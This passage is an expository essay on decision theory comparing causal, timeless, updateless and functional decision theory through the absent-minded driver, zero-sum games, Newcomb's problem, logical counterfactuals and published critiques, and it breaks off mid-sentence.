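CDT intervenes on the node for the agent's act, while TDT intervenes on C, the node for the output of the agent's computation. Suppose C has only one arrow, which runs to the act, and the act always matches C:

1. Setting C to option a makes the act a.
2. Anything else downstream of C is also downstream of the act, so C can affect it only through the act.
3. Everything that is not downstream of the act keeps its old probability under both interventions.
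4. Therefore P(o | do(C = a)) = P(o | do(act = a)) for every outcome o, and the two formulas give every option the same value.

In an example from *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an agent decides whether to have surgery, and its payoff also depends on a variable called Destiny, which is equally likely to be good or bad. With surgery the agent gets $90 or $0, an average of $45. Without surgery it gets $100 or $10, an average of $55, so CDT declines. TDT calculates the same averages if Destiny doesn't depend on the agent's computation. If the computation affected Destiny directly, that could change TDT's averages but not CDT's.

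The equivalent requirement for UDT is that the world program calls S, the agent's program, only once and contains no other subroutine whose output depends logically on S's output. The choice of output then has no logical consequences beyond its causal ones.

These results concern the formulas, and a program that must prove what its options lead to can still go wrong when it is alone, as the agent in Troll Bridge does. orthonormal's TDT program avoids such errors in one-player games because the strategies it copies include those that always make the same move. Against an opponent that always throws Rock, no strategy does better than always throwing Paper, which earns 1. The program then proves that the opponent will throw Rock against it too, and throws Paper. Both the TDT and CDT programs need an inference module strong enough to prove this.

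### A sequence of decisions

UDT chooses a whole policy in advance, while CDT chooses one act at a time and updates on what it has seen. For a lone agent with perfect memory, this difference doesn't matter. Perfect memory means that each observation, o, includes everything the agent has seen and done so far. The agent can therefore meet o at most once, and its response to o can't change the probability of meeting it. The value of any policy splits into two parts:

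E(U) = P(o doesn't occur) × E(U | o doesn't occur) + P(o occurs) × E(U | o occurs)

Changing only the response to o changes only the last factor, which is what CDT maximizes when the agent sees o. If another act were better than the policy's response by CDT's standard, switching to that act would raise the policy's value. The best policy therefore agrees with CDT at every point the agent can reach, though it can prescribe anything elsewhere.

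The converse also holds if the agent plans backwards from its last decisions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) cites as a well-known result that, with perfect memory, a plan is optimal if and only if the agent never reaches a point where it would prefer a different plan for the rest of the problem.

A LessWrong commenter offered a sufficient condition for CDT and UDT to give the same output in a world program. The possible inputs to S must have a fixed order, and in every run each call to S must use a later input than the call before, so that no input repeats. One can then find the best policy by working backward from the last input. No further call follows it, so one can try each output, substitute the best into the program, and move to the previous input. Newcomb's problem violates the condition when the predictor runs S,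 because the predictor and the agent both call S with the same input.

The condition is not quite sufficient, because it allows an agent to forget. Suppose an agent chooses L or R, forgets its choice, and then chooses l or r. It gets 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and nothing otherwise. The two inputs, "first choice" and "second choice", come in order and never repeat. But the best second choice depends on the first, which the agent has forgotten, so it can't solve the problem by working backwards. An agent that expects to choose l will choose L, then assume at the second choice that it chose L, and so choose l and get 1. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and gets 2. Piccione and Rubinstein use a similar example to show that an agent can be stuck with a bad plan when it can change only one choice at a time. The problem disappears if every input also includes the earlier inputs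 and outputs.

Under this condition, a predictor's call to S also counts as a place where the agent might be. In counterfactual mugging where Omega simulates the agent, each world calls S once, so the condition holds. But a CDT agent pays only if it thinks it may be the simulation.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

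The absent-minded driver is alone and nobody predicts him, but one decision controls his act at both intersections. C therefore has two arrows, and the argument for a single decision doesn't apply. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* describes the case as noteworthy among Newcomb-like problems because the correlation comes only from imperfect memory.

Suppose the driver uses a random device that tells him to continue with probability p at each intersection. The plan is worth:

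(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff peaks at 4/3, when he continues with probability p = 2/3. Always continuing yields 1, and always exiting yields 0. Randomizing helps him even though he has no opponent. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Isbell, a lone agent can gain by randomizing only if it might face the same information more than once in a single run.

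UDT chooses p = 2/3 from the formula above and doesn't need to ask which intersection the driver is at. CDT has to ask, because it evaluates his act at the intersection he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein's preferred belief rule uses long-run frequencies. If he continues two thirds of the time, he meets the first intersection on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so three fifths of his visits are to the first. CDT then compares:

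- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continue now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The 2 is what he expects after passing the first intersection, since he will then continue with probability 2/3 and get 1, or exit with probability 1/3 and get 4.

The two acts are equally good, so CDT has no objection to the plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

The result depends on how the driver assigns probabilities to which intersection he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who divides each trip's probability equally among the intersections on that trip. One third of trips include one intersection and two thirds include two, so he gives the first a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so under CDT he should continue more often than planned. He would keep to his plan only if p were about 0.74.

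Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox arises when the driver assumes that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at the other intersection. With the frequency rule, he values a new p at:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, which he values at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He wants to abandon the plan even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. The only plan he would keep is p = 4/9.

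| What he takes his choice to control | How he estimates his location | Plan he would keep | Its value at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This intersection | Share of all visits | p = 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This intersection | Equal shares of each trip | p ≈ 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Both intersections | Share of all visits | p = 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both intersections | Equal shares of each trip | p = 1/2 | 1.25 |

Only the first two rows describe CDT, which holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, including the random device's output at the other intersection.

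One reason to prefer the frequency rule is that a driver who bets by the equal-shares rule can lose money on average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether he passes one intersection or two, and he always continues. At every intersection someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short trip and costs $1 otherwise. The equal-shares rule gives the short trip a probability of one half, so he always accepts. He wins $1.10 on short trips but loses $2 on long ones, an average loss of 45 cents per trip. The frequency rule gives the short trip a probability of one third, so he refuses. Piccione and Rubinstein give this example but still consider both rules reasonable.

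They have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, though they say that committing to the plan made at the bar is obviously the right rule of behaviour. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They think the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent.

### When CDT accepts the best policy

The result in the first row is general. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes CDT's test if the agent uses the frequency rule and treats its other choices as fixed. Jessica Taylor connects this with UDT in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for the frequency rule. In Taylor's environments, the agent has no memory beyond its current observation, its policy may randomize, and that policy affects things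 only through copies of the agent that act on it. These environments include the absent-minded driver, and also Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates the agent.

The proof changes the policy slightly so that, after some observation, the agent chooses act b a little more often and act a a little less often. Each state where the agent makes that observation contributes to the change in the policy's total value in proportion to how often the agent expects to be there multiplied by how much better b is than a. CDT with the frequency rule adds up the same products, scaled by a positive constant. So if CDT prefers b, the change improves the policy, which means the original policy wasn't the best.

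The value of the driver's plan is 4p − 3p², which changes with p at a rate of 4 − 6p. Under the frequency rule, CDT values continuing above exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the number of intersections he expects to meet. Both the rate and the CDT difference are zero at p = 2/3, so the answers match.

The converse does not hold, because CDT can also endorse a policy that UDT rejects. Suppose exiting at the first intersection is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and reaching the motel is worth 2. A driver who always exits is sure that he is at the first intersection. If he continued this once, he would expect to exit at the next intersection and get 0, so CDT recommends exiting. He gets 1, although always continuing would get him 2. UDT selects that policy because it considers changing his acts at both intersections together.

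Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the method extends to other Newcomb-like problems. They model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real. With a probability of one third on each position, the average gain is about $332,667, so CDT takes one box.

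In a harder example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice. Theodora's probability of cooperating, plotted against Dorothea's, follows a curve. Cooper and colleagues reproduce this curve by having Theodora run three simulations of Dorothea before each choice and, with probability 5/6, do what the majority of them did. Dorothea then assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT accepts never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The third is the best policy available to her, but the second is the worst.

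Cooper and colleagues show that some version of the method works whenever the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly enough with the agent's policy. If their behaviour changes abruptly, there are cases where no reasonable belief rule leads a CDT agent to accept the best policy. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as EDT would, by counting everything correlated with it. A CDT agent could disagree about which policy is best if, for example, Omega had already scanned the agent.

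These results suggest that CDT and UDT are closer than they first appear, but only if the agent believes it might be inside the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with any prediction that behaves exactly as it does, which assumes much more than that Omega runs a copy of the agent.

This doesn't affect the one-player part of orthonormal's condition within his tournament. A program gives only one output per round, and in a one-player game nothing else runs it, so the driver's problem can't arise. Outside the tournament, CDT and UDT can give different answers for a lone agent who forgets, and when they do, UDT's policy has the higher average payoff.

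### What announcing a strategy costs

In a zero-sum game the opponent may read the agent's code and respond to it, so C can have an arrow to the opponent's move. The match with CDT then depends on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x be the row player's mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each row, and let y be the column player's. Let u(x, y) be the row player's average winnings. For some number v, the value of the game:

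max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

On the left, the row player announces its mixed strategy first and the opponent replies in the most damaging way. In the middle, the opponent announces first. The two values are equal, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy loses nothing by announcing it.

Take a game with these winnings for the row player:

| | Left | Right |
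|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability x, it averages 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 against Left and −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x against Right. An opponent who knows x picks the column with the lower average. The row player does best by making the two averages equal, which gives x = 1/3 and a value of 1/3. In equilibrium, the opponent chooses Left with probability 1/3, which holds the row player to an average of 1/3 whatever it does.

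Now let r(x) be the opponent's reply if the agent's computation returns x. TDT and UDT choose the x that maximizes u(x, r(x)). What they get depends on the kind of opponent:

- An equilibrium strategy earns at least v against any reply, so the best x earns at least v too.
- If the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, no x earns more than v. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy and gets v.
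- If the opponent's strategy doesn't depend on x, the agent chooses the best reply to it, as CDT would.

The CDT program gets the same payoffs against the last two kinds of opponent. An opponent who responds foolishly to the agent may let TDT earn more than v, which orthonormal's condition allows.

CDT and TDT randomize for different reasons. In the game above, a CDT agent who expects the opponent to play Left with probability 1/3 gets an average of 1/3 from either row. Its formula therefore gives it no reason to mix them in any particular proportion, and the CDT program has to include the equilibrium strategy as a separate step. A TDT agent facing an opponent who can predict its mixed strategy calculates that x = 1/3 earns 1/3, x = 1/2 earns 0, and either row alone earns −1, so it chooses x = 1/3 by applying its usual rule.

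orthonormal says only that his TDT program handles zero-sum games for the same reasons as CDT. The details work out because he lets programs treat an equilibrium strategy as one more option. The constant strategies it can copy therefore include one that always plays the equilibrium, which earns at least v against anybody. As long as the program gives this strategy credit for v even when it can't deduce the opponent's reply, the strategy it selects will earn at least v. Its final check confirms that the opponent will give it at least as much, and if the check fails, it plays the equilibrium anyway.

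### Opponents who foresee the draw

The minimax theorem assumes that the opponent can know the agent's probabilities but not which row the agent will draw. A stronger predictor might foresee the draw, perhaps because the agent uses a random number generator that the predictor can also run. In the game above, this predictor answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The agent gets −1 whatever it does, so TDT and CDT do equally badly.

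In other games, TDT and CDT can choose differently. If the payoff for Bottom and Left changes from −1 to −2, the equilibrium strategy is to play Top with probability 3/7, and the value of the game is 1/7. The CDT program plays this strategy if it can't deduce the opponent's move. An opponent who foresees each draw holds it to −1 on Top and −2 on Bottom, for an average of about −1.57. A TDT agent that knows about the foresight always plays Top, because Top leads to −1 and Bottom to −2. It does better than CDT by not randomizing, since randomizing doesn't protect against an opponent who foresees the draws. The programs in orthonormal's tournament have private sources of randomness, so no opponent there can foresee their draws.

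### Playing against a copy

A different difficulty arises when a program plays against its own copy. In the game with payoffs 3, −1, −1 and 1, suppose the program plays the rows and the copy plays the columns. If the program assumes that their choices always correspond, with Top paired with Left and Bottom with Right, it expects 3 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so it plays Top. On the same assumption, the copy expects −3 from Left and −1 from Right, so it plays Right. The resulting choices are Top and Right, so the assumption is false and the row player gets −1.

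The two programs share their code but receive different inputs, because each is told which side it is playing. TDT must therefore use a separate node for each input. If each side then assumes that the other can predict its mixed strategy and will choose the most damaging reply, both play the equilibrium, and the row player gets 1/3 on average.

Suppose an updateless agent will play against its copy, doesn't yet know which side it will play, considers each equally likely, and cares about its own winnings. Whatever its policy wins on one side, the same policy loses on the other, so every policy is worth exactly 0. CDT also averages 0, since it gets 1/3 as the row player and −1/3 as the column player, but UDT gives the agent no reason to prefer the equilibrium to any other policy against its copy. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it could always throw Rock and draw every round.

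### Newcomb's problem as a game

In orthonormal's tournament, Newcomb's problem is a game against a predictor, P, that earns something for being right. His version uses smaller stakes, with 1 in the transparent box and 100 in the opaque one when it is full. Let P earn 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With X's payoff listed first:

| | P predicts one box | P predicts two boxes |
|---|---|---|
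| X takes one box | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |
| X takes both boxes | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

X's payoff is 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, but if P can read X's choice from X's code, X gets 100 by taking one box. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, being predictable can't raise X's payoff above the game's value, v, against an opponent who replies well.

This version differs from the usual problem if X can randomize and P can foresee only the probabilities. Suppose X takes one box with probability 0.51. P is still more likely to be right if it predicts one box, so it fills the opaque box, and X averages 0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × 101 = 100.49. To keep X from gaining this way, P would have to leave the box empty whenever it expects X to randomize.

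If X's payoffs stay the same but P's payoff becomes the negative of X's, P no longer cares about predicting correctly and does best by leaving the opaque box empty whatever X does. The game is now zero-sum, and its value to X is 1. A TDT agent calculates that taking one box leads to 0 and taking both leads to 1, so it takes both, as CDT does.

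## Deciding what depends on the choice

TDT gives the same answer as CDT when the agent's computation affects nothing except the agent's own act. In other problems, applying TDT, UDT or FDT requires knowing what else would be different if the computation returned another output. So far, people have mostly supplied this information by hand, by drawing a graph or writing a world program. We can say the theories work without special rules only if a general method can supply it.

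### Supposing the impossible

A computation that returns "one box" could not have returned "two boxes". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and a logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about the output of a computation.

Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and that this would still seem true after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. But ordinary logic doesn't favour this claim over its opposite, because anything follows from a contradiction, including that the encryption would be fine.

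Conditional probability doesn't help either, because it is undefined for an act that the agent is certain it won't do. Keeping a little uncertainty about its own act avoids this, but the agent can still choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is almost certain to take $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, which would leave her $900 worse off. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. Her conditional probabilities are well defined and accurate, but those for taking the $100 mostly reflect cases where a ray has hit her, so they don't measure what she would gain by choosing the $100 herself.

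Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an operator, true(S), that gives the agent's probabilities on the supposition that a mathematical sentence S is true. FDT would then need no graph:

FDT*: choose the a that maximizes E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

They don't know how to define this operator, so their official formula takes a graph as an extra input.

### Graphs with logical nodes

Soares and Fallenstein examine two formal attempts. The first uses a graph like TDT's, with nodes for algorithms as well as physical events.

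Someone has to build the graph first, starting from a detailed description of the world in terms of transistors or molecules, not algorithms. A general method would have to recognise that an opponent runs the agent's algorithm even if the opponent's code is in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to recognise opponents that are not exact copies but whose moves still depend on the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the right graph, the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 42 and defecting 38. A method that detected only exact copies would leave out the arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's move and recommend defecting.

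The other obstacle is determining how a change in the algorithm's output would affect the rest of the graph. If the agent's algorithm returned something else, a program that copies it 80% of the time would clearly be affected. It is less clear what would happen to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to another agent that relies on a rough model of this one.

Arithmetic has the same difficulty. Suppose that 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186. One could add another 678 and conclude that 678 × 988 is 669,846, or keep the true value of 678 × 988, which is 669,864, and give up the rule that connects the two products. Arithmetic doesn't determine whether to give up the true value or the rule.

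### Letting proofs find the dependences

The second attempt is proof-based UDT, which needs no graph because it searches for proofs about the environment as a whole.

Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a version of retro blackmail in which the program cannot rewrite itself. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the search begins with 0. It finds no proof that a policy of paying leads to 0, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's simulation would also refuse. The program therefore refuses, without anyone having to draw an arrow from its decision to the simulation.

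This works when a proof can follow the whole prediction, but chance or other proof-searching agents can prevent a proof from doing so. The search order stops spurious conditionals from harming the agent, but it doesn't make them accurate statements of what depends on what. For example, the program gives bad advice to the agent that always chooses Low. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

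The program could handle chance by calculating expected utility conditional on its output, but the outputs it doesn't choose would again have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

### What it means for a function to return something else

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of supposing an impossible proposition. Mathematicians seem to do this in proofs by contradiction, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime, but they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

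Even if one blocked some of these inferences, the agent would presumably still be certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies what the function really returns. The agent would therefore be certain of the premises while denying the conclusion, which ordinary probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximization from simpler constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT. This incoherence undermines their claim too, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

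Schwarz also asks what should stay fixed in FDT's hypotheticals. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If it had returned A in the first, would it still have returned B′ in the second? If not, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in an unrelated problem. Levinstein and Soares answer this only in part in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They have every instance of the function change together, but this doesn't determine what happens to other functions.

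Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People can also often tell when someone is predicting them, and consider how a different choice would have changed the prediction. An FDT agent needs to answer only this narrower kind of question, about the effects of a different choice. These human abilities are a good reason to think that useful heuristics exist. However, mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may be able to prove what it will do.

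In the comments on a later critique, Abram Demski answers the worry about incoherent probabilities by pointing to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything one's beliefs imply. He concedes that so far it has produced only the kind of conditionals EDT uses. He also says the lack of a definition would seem damning if any other decision theory could avoid the problem, but he doesn't think one can.

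### Which processes run the same algorithm

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", because nobody can tell what it recommends without an account of what depends on the choice. He also argues that the physical facts about a system don't settle which algorithm it runs.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each answer and so runs a different algorithm. If the foreign country instead uses the sign to mark positive numbers and leaves negative ones unmarked, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator's physical workings are the same under either interpretation.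 MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether FDT takes one box, also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

If two processes counted as running the same algorithm whenever some mapping matched their states, far too many would qualify. For example, if part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an agent considering a different choice would have to imagine a different economy too. The objection is still current. A LessWrong post from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quotes the calculator example.

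One commenter replied that it doesn't matter whether the two calculators count as the same, because they are isomorphic (relabelling the outputs turns one into the other). If a simulation answers "deux boîtes" where the agent says "two boxes", the agent can still work out what each pair of answers leads to. The relevant interpretation is the one that affects the payoffs. This reply is convincing for the calculators, since anyone who sees one display can predict the other whatever the minus sign means, but it is less convincing for the economy. One could require a mapping simple enough to predict one process from the other before both have run, but the theory would then need a definition of "simple".

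Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude accidental matches and regards this as one of the main obstacles. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computation a brain performs already needs there to be facts about which computations are running. This argument won't persuade people who reject that view of the mind.

MacAskill's next example concerns the line between a predictor and a lesion. Suppose a physical process, S, makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT should treat S like the lesion and take both boxes. Now suppose that another agent looks at S and adds the money if S will make the player take one box. MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one box, and finds it arbitrary that adding this agent should matter so much. If the agent is made gradually less sophisticated, some tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

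Several commenters replied that any theory that picks the best option has such switches. A traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels, for example, switches when its price rises above the other's. But the two hotels are almost equally good at that point, whereas adding an arrow to a graph can suddenly make one-boxing worth $1,000,000 more. A better reply is to give the arrow a strength, like the probability g in the earlier model of an imperfect predictor, so that the advantage of one-boxing changes smoothly, although the theory then needs a method for finding g.

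A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* questioned whether FDT would switch at all. In the commenter's graph, S still comes before the decision, so the money doesn't depend on what the agent's computation returns. "Are we making different graphs?" the commenter asked. Both people were well informed and had read the same story, but they had apparently drawn different arrows in their graphs.

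### Dividing the world into agents and everything else

orthonormal's TDT program needs no logical counterfactuals about itself, but it does need to know in advance which part of the world is the agent, X, which is the other agent, Y, and which is the game, G. A reader of *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, the post that introduced the program, objected that the world doesn't divide cleanly into an agent, other agents and "dumb matter". The reader wanted orthonormal at least to acknowledge the problem and say how one might solve it in principle. A later commenter noted that this had received no reply.

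In Newcomb's problem, the division can change the CDT program's choice. Suppose the game's code runs X to decide whether to fill the opaque box, then runs X again to get X's choice. The CDT program substitutes each option in both places, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. If a separate program, Y, makes the prediction, the CDT program holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes. The TDT program takes one box in both versions.

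The TDT program can also go wrong if the game predicts X with a rewritten version that always gives the same output as X but never mentions it. Substitution misses this version, so the prediction looks fixed, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The tournament rules exclude this case because payoffs can depend only on the outputs of X and Y, but nothing excludes it outside the tournament. Proof-based UDT doesn't need the division, since it reasons about the environment as a whole, but it has the drawbacks described above.

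### Whether CDT has the same gap

Critics object that TDT and UDT rely on an account of what depends on the choice that has yet to be worked out. Demski replies that CDT also takes its causal structure as given, an answer he credits to Yudkowsky's original paper on TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the inputs to the two theories in the same way. CDT's input is also harder to provide than it looks. A full physical description of a computer has no single node for "the agent's act", and the agent may be spread over several machines. Soares and Fallenstein add that some choices may need so much computation that the machine overheats. A graph that reduces the act to one node may omit the information needed to predict this.

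The comparison is fair but incomplete. People can test causal arrows by experiment, but they can't make a fixed computation return a different output to see what would follow. Demski suggests that logical dependence may sometimes be easier to learn than causal independence. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see the other player match every move. It could infer that it controls both players more easily than it could discover that they run on separate computers, though he admits that this inference would be an accident of treating mathematical uncertainty like physical uncertainty.

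Yudkowsky and Soares also object, as Yudkowsky did about Bob, that a CDT agent supposes something impossible when it imagines acting differently while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this, since the agent can imagine both taking one box and having a decision function that returns "one box". That scenario is false but possible if the agent's brain could have worked slightly differently and the predictor can make mistakes.

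Demski argued that physics is mathematics, so CDT's counterfactuals must be mathematical too. A commenter replied that one can take the equations of a physical system, change its state at one moment and calculate what happens next. The change breaks a physical law, but the calculation is well defined. Demski agreed that his argument was not enough and withdrew it. CDT therefore has a smaller gap, which is that it has no general way to locate the agent's act in a physical description.

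### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition doesn't contradict any mathematics. It works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines what kind of agent it faces, but it seems to fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, for the same reason that updateless CDT defects there.

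A second approach is to condition on the agent's choice, as EDT does. The UDT formulas in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's 2025 paper do this, and MacDermott and colleagues thought that updateless EDT could probably replace FDT. But this approach needs a rule to ensure that every option has a probability above zero. The correlations that misled the agent in the cosmic-ray problem can also return, and the agent in Troll Bridge refused to cross even though it followed such a rule.

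Demski also proposes describing a problem as a one-player game tree. UDT then picks the policy with the highest expected value under the prior and doesn't need logical counterfactuals. He acknowledges that this doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. The tree must show every place where the agent's policy takes effect, including inside a prediction, so whoever draws it has already decided what depends on the choice.

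*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, suggests it may be possible to prove that the imagined worlds used in FDT are free of contradiction. It notes that FDT has no system of axioms yet, and its hope that FDT's suppositions are limited enough for such a proof is speculative.

### Whether the ad-hoc element has gone or moved

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "does not require ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem". This is true of the formula, which doesn't mention any particular problem or opponent, but very little follows from the formula until someone supplies the graph. If the only arrow from the agent's computation runs to its act, FDT gives the same answers as CDT. If arrows run to everything that correlates with the act, FDT can give the same answers as EDT. FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem only because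 whoever drew the graphs put an arrow from the computation to the prediction and none to the lesion.

This is a problem only if the person has no reason for the arrows apart from the answers they produce. In orthonormal's tournament, the code of both programs is available, and a proof can often show that one output follows the other. In those cases the proof is an independent reason for the arrows, so they are not ad hoc. If the predictor is a person who reads faces and is right 90% of the time, there is no code to inspect. Someone has to judge whether her prediction responds to the decision itself or to something merely correlated with it. No general method exists for this, so there is still an ad hoc element, now in the description of the problem.

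Even a graph drawn by hand is more constrained than a list of special clauses. If the same Omega started rewarding people who take both boxes, the payoffs would change but the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction would not, and an FDT agent would take both boxes. The clause "take one box from Omega" would give the wrong answer, and the programmer would have to write another.

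## Fair problems, and whether winning is the right test

Even with the right graph, FDT gets Newcomb's problem right only if taking one box is the correct answer. orthonormal's fourth condition requires that answer, and the usual argument for it is that people who take one box end up richer. This argument assumes that the money measures how well they chose, which causal decision theorists deny. It also assumes that we can set aside problems designed to punish a particular way of thinking, but it is hard to say exactly which problems those are.

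### The dominance argument

The philosopher James Joyce tells Newcomb's story without boxes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes his version, in which a rich psychologist stops someone on a Monday and holds out a thousand-dollar bill. On the previous Friday he predicted whether the person would accept it, and he put $1,000,000 in the person's bank account if he expected a refusal. The argument for accepting, which corresponds to taking both boxes, goes as follows:

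1. The prediction is over, so nothing the person does now can change the bank balance.
2. If the million is there, accepting leads to $1,001,000 and refusing to $1,000,000. If it isn't, accepting leads to $1,000 and refusing to nothing. Accepting is $1,000 better either way.
3. If one option is better in every possible state of the world, and the choice does not affect which state obtains, it is rational to take that option.
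4. Therefore the person should accept.

The first two premises follow from the story, so the dispute is over what "affect" means in the third premise. Causal theorists require only that the act has no causal influence on the state. Evidential theorists also require that the act provides no evidence about the state, but here it provides strong evidence. For TDT, the state must not depend on the output of the agent's computation.

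*Cheating Death in Damascus* challenges the causal reading with a case called Death on Olympus. Death decides in advance which of three places to visit, then tells the agent that he is coming tomorrow. He predicts perfectly, but an agent who managed to be somewhere else would live forever, which is worth $1,000. Going to Damascus or Aleppo is free. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

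| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities beat Olympus in every column, so the dominance argument rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the agent gets 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. Levinstein and Soares conclude that climbing is optimal even though it is causally dominated. A causal theorist can reject this verdict along with one-boxing, since the payoff in both cases depends on a prediction that the act doesn't cause. That position is consistent, but an agent who follows it gives up a sure 500 for a sure 0.

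### Why the one-boxers are rich

Causal theorists agree that one-boxers tend to be richer. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarize him, Joyce explains this by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could make any theory look good by rewarding the people who follow it. If it paid only people who pick the option that comes first alphabetically, they would be rich too, but nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically.

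Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor responds to how people decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. They add that bad answers in other problems can show that a theory's success was a fluke, as EDT's answer in the smoking lesion does. But calling one-boxing irrational can't count against a new theory, because that is the point in dispute.

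Greene agrees that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality as such, since it pays people according to how it predicts they will act. He thinks causal theorists should stop using that excuse and accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem. This seems right, because if the third premise is true on its causal reading, two-boxing is rational however much it costs, and the wealth of one-boxers is no objection.

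### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene's own argument for one-boxing treats decision theory as an experimental science. A drug trial varies the treatment and holds other things constant. Newcomb's problem permits two such experiments:

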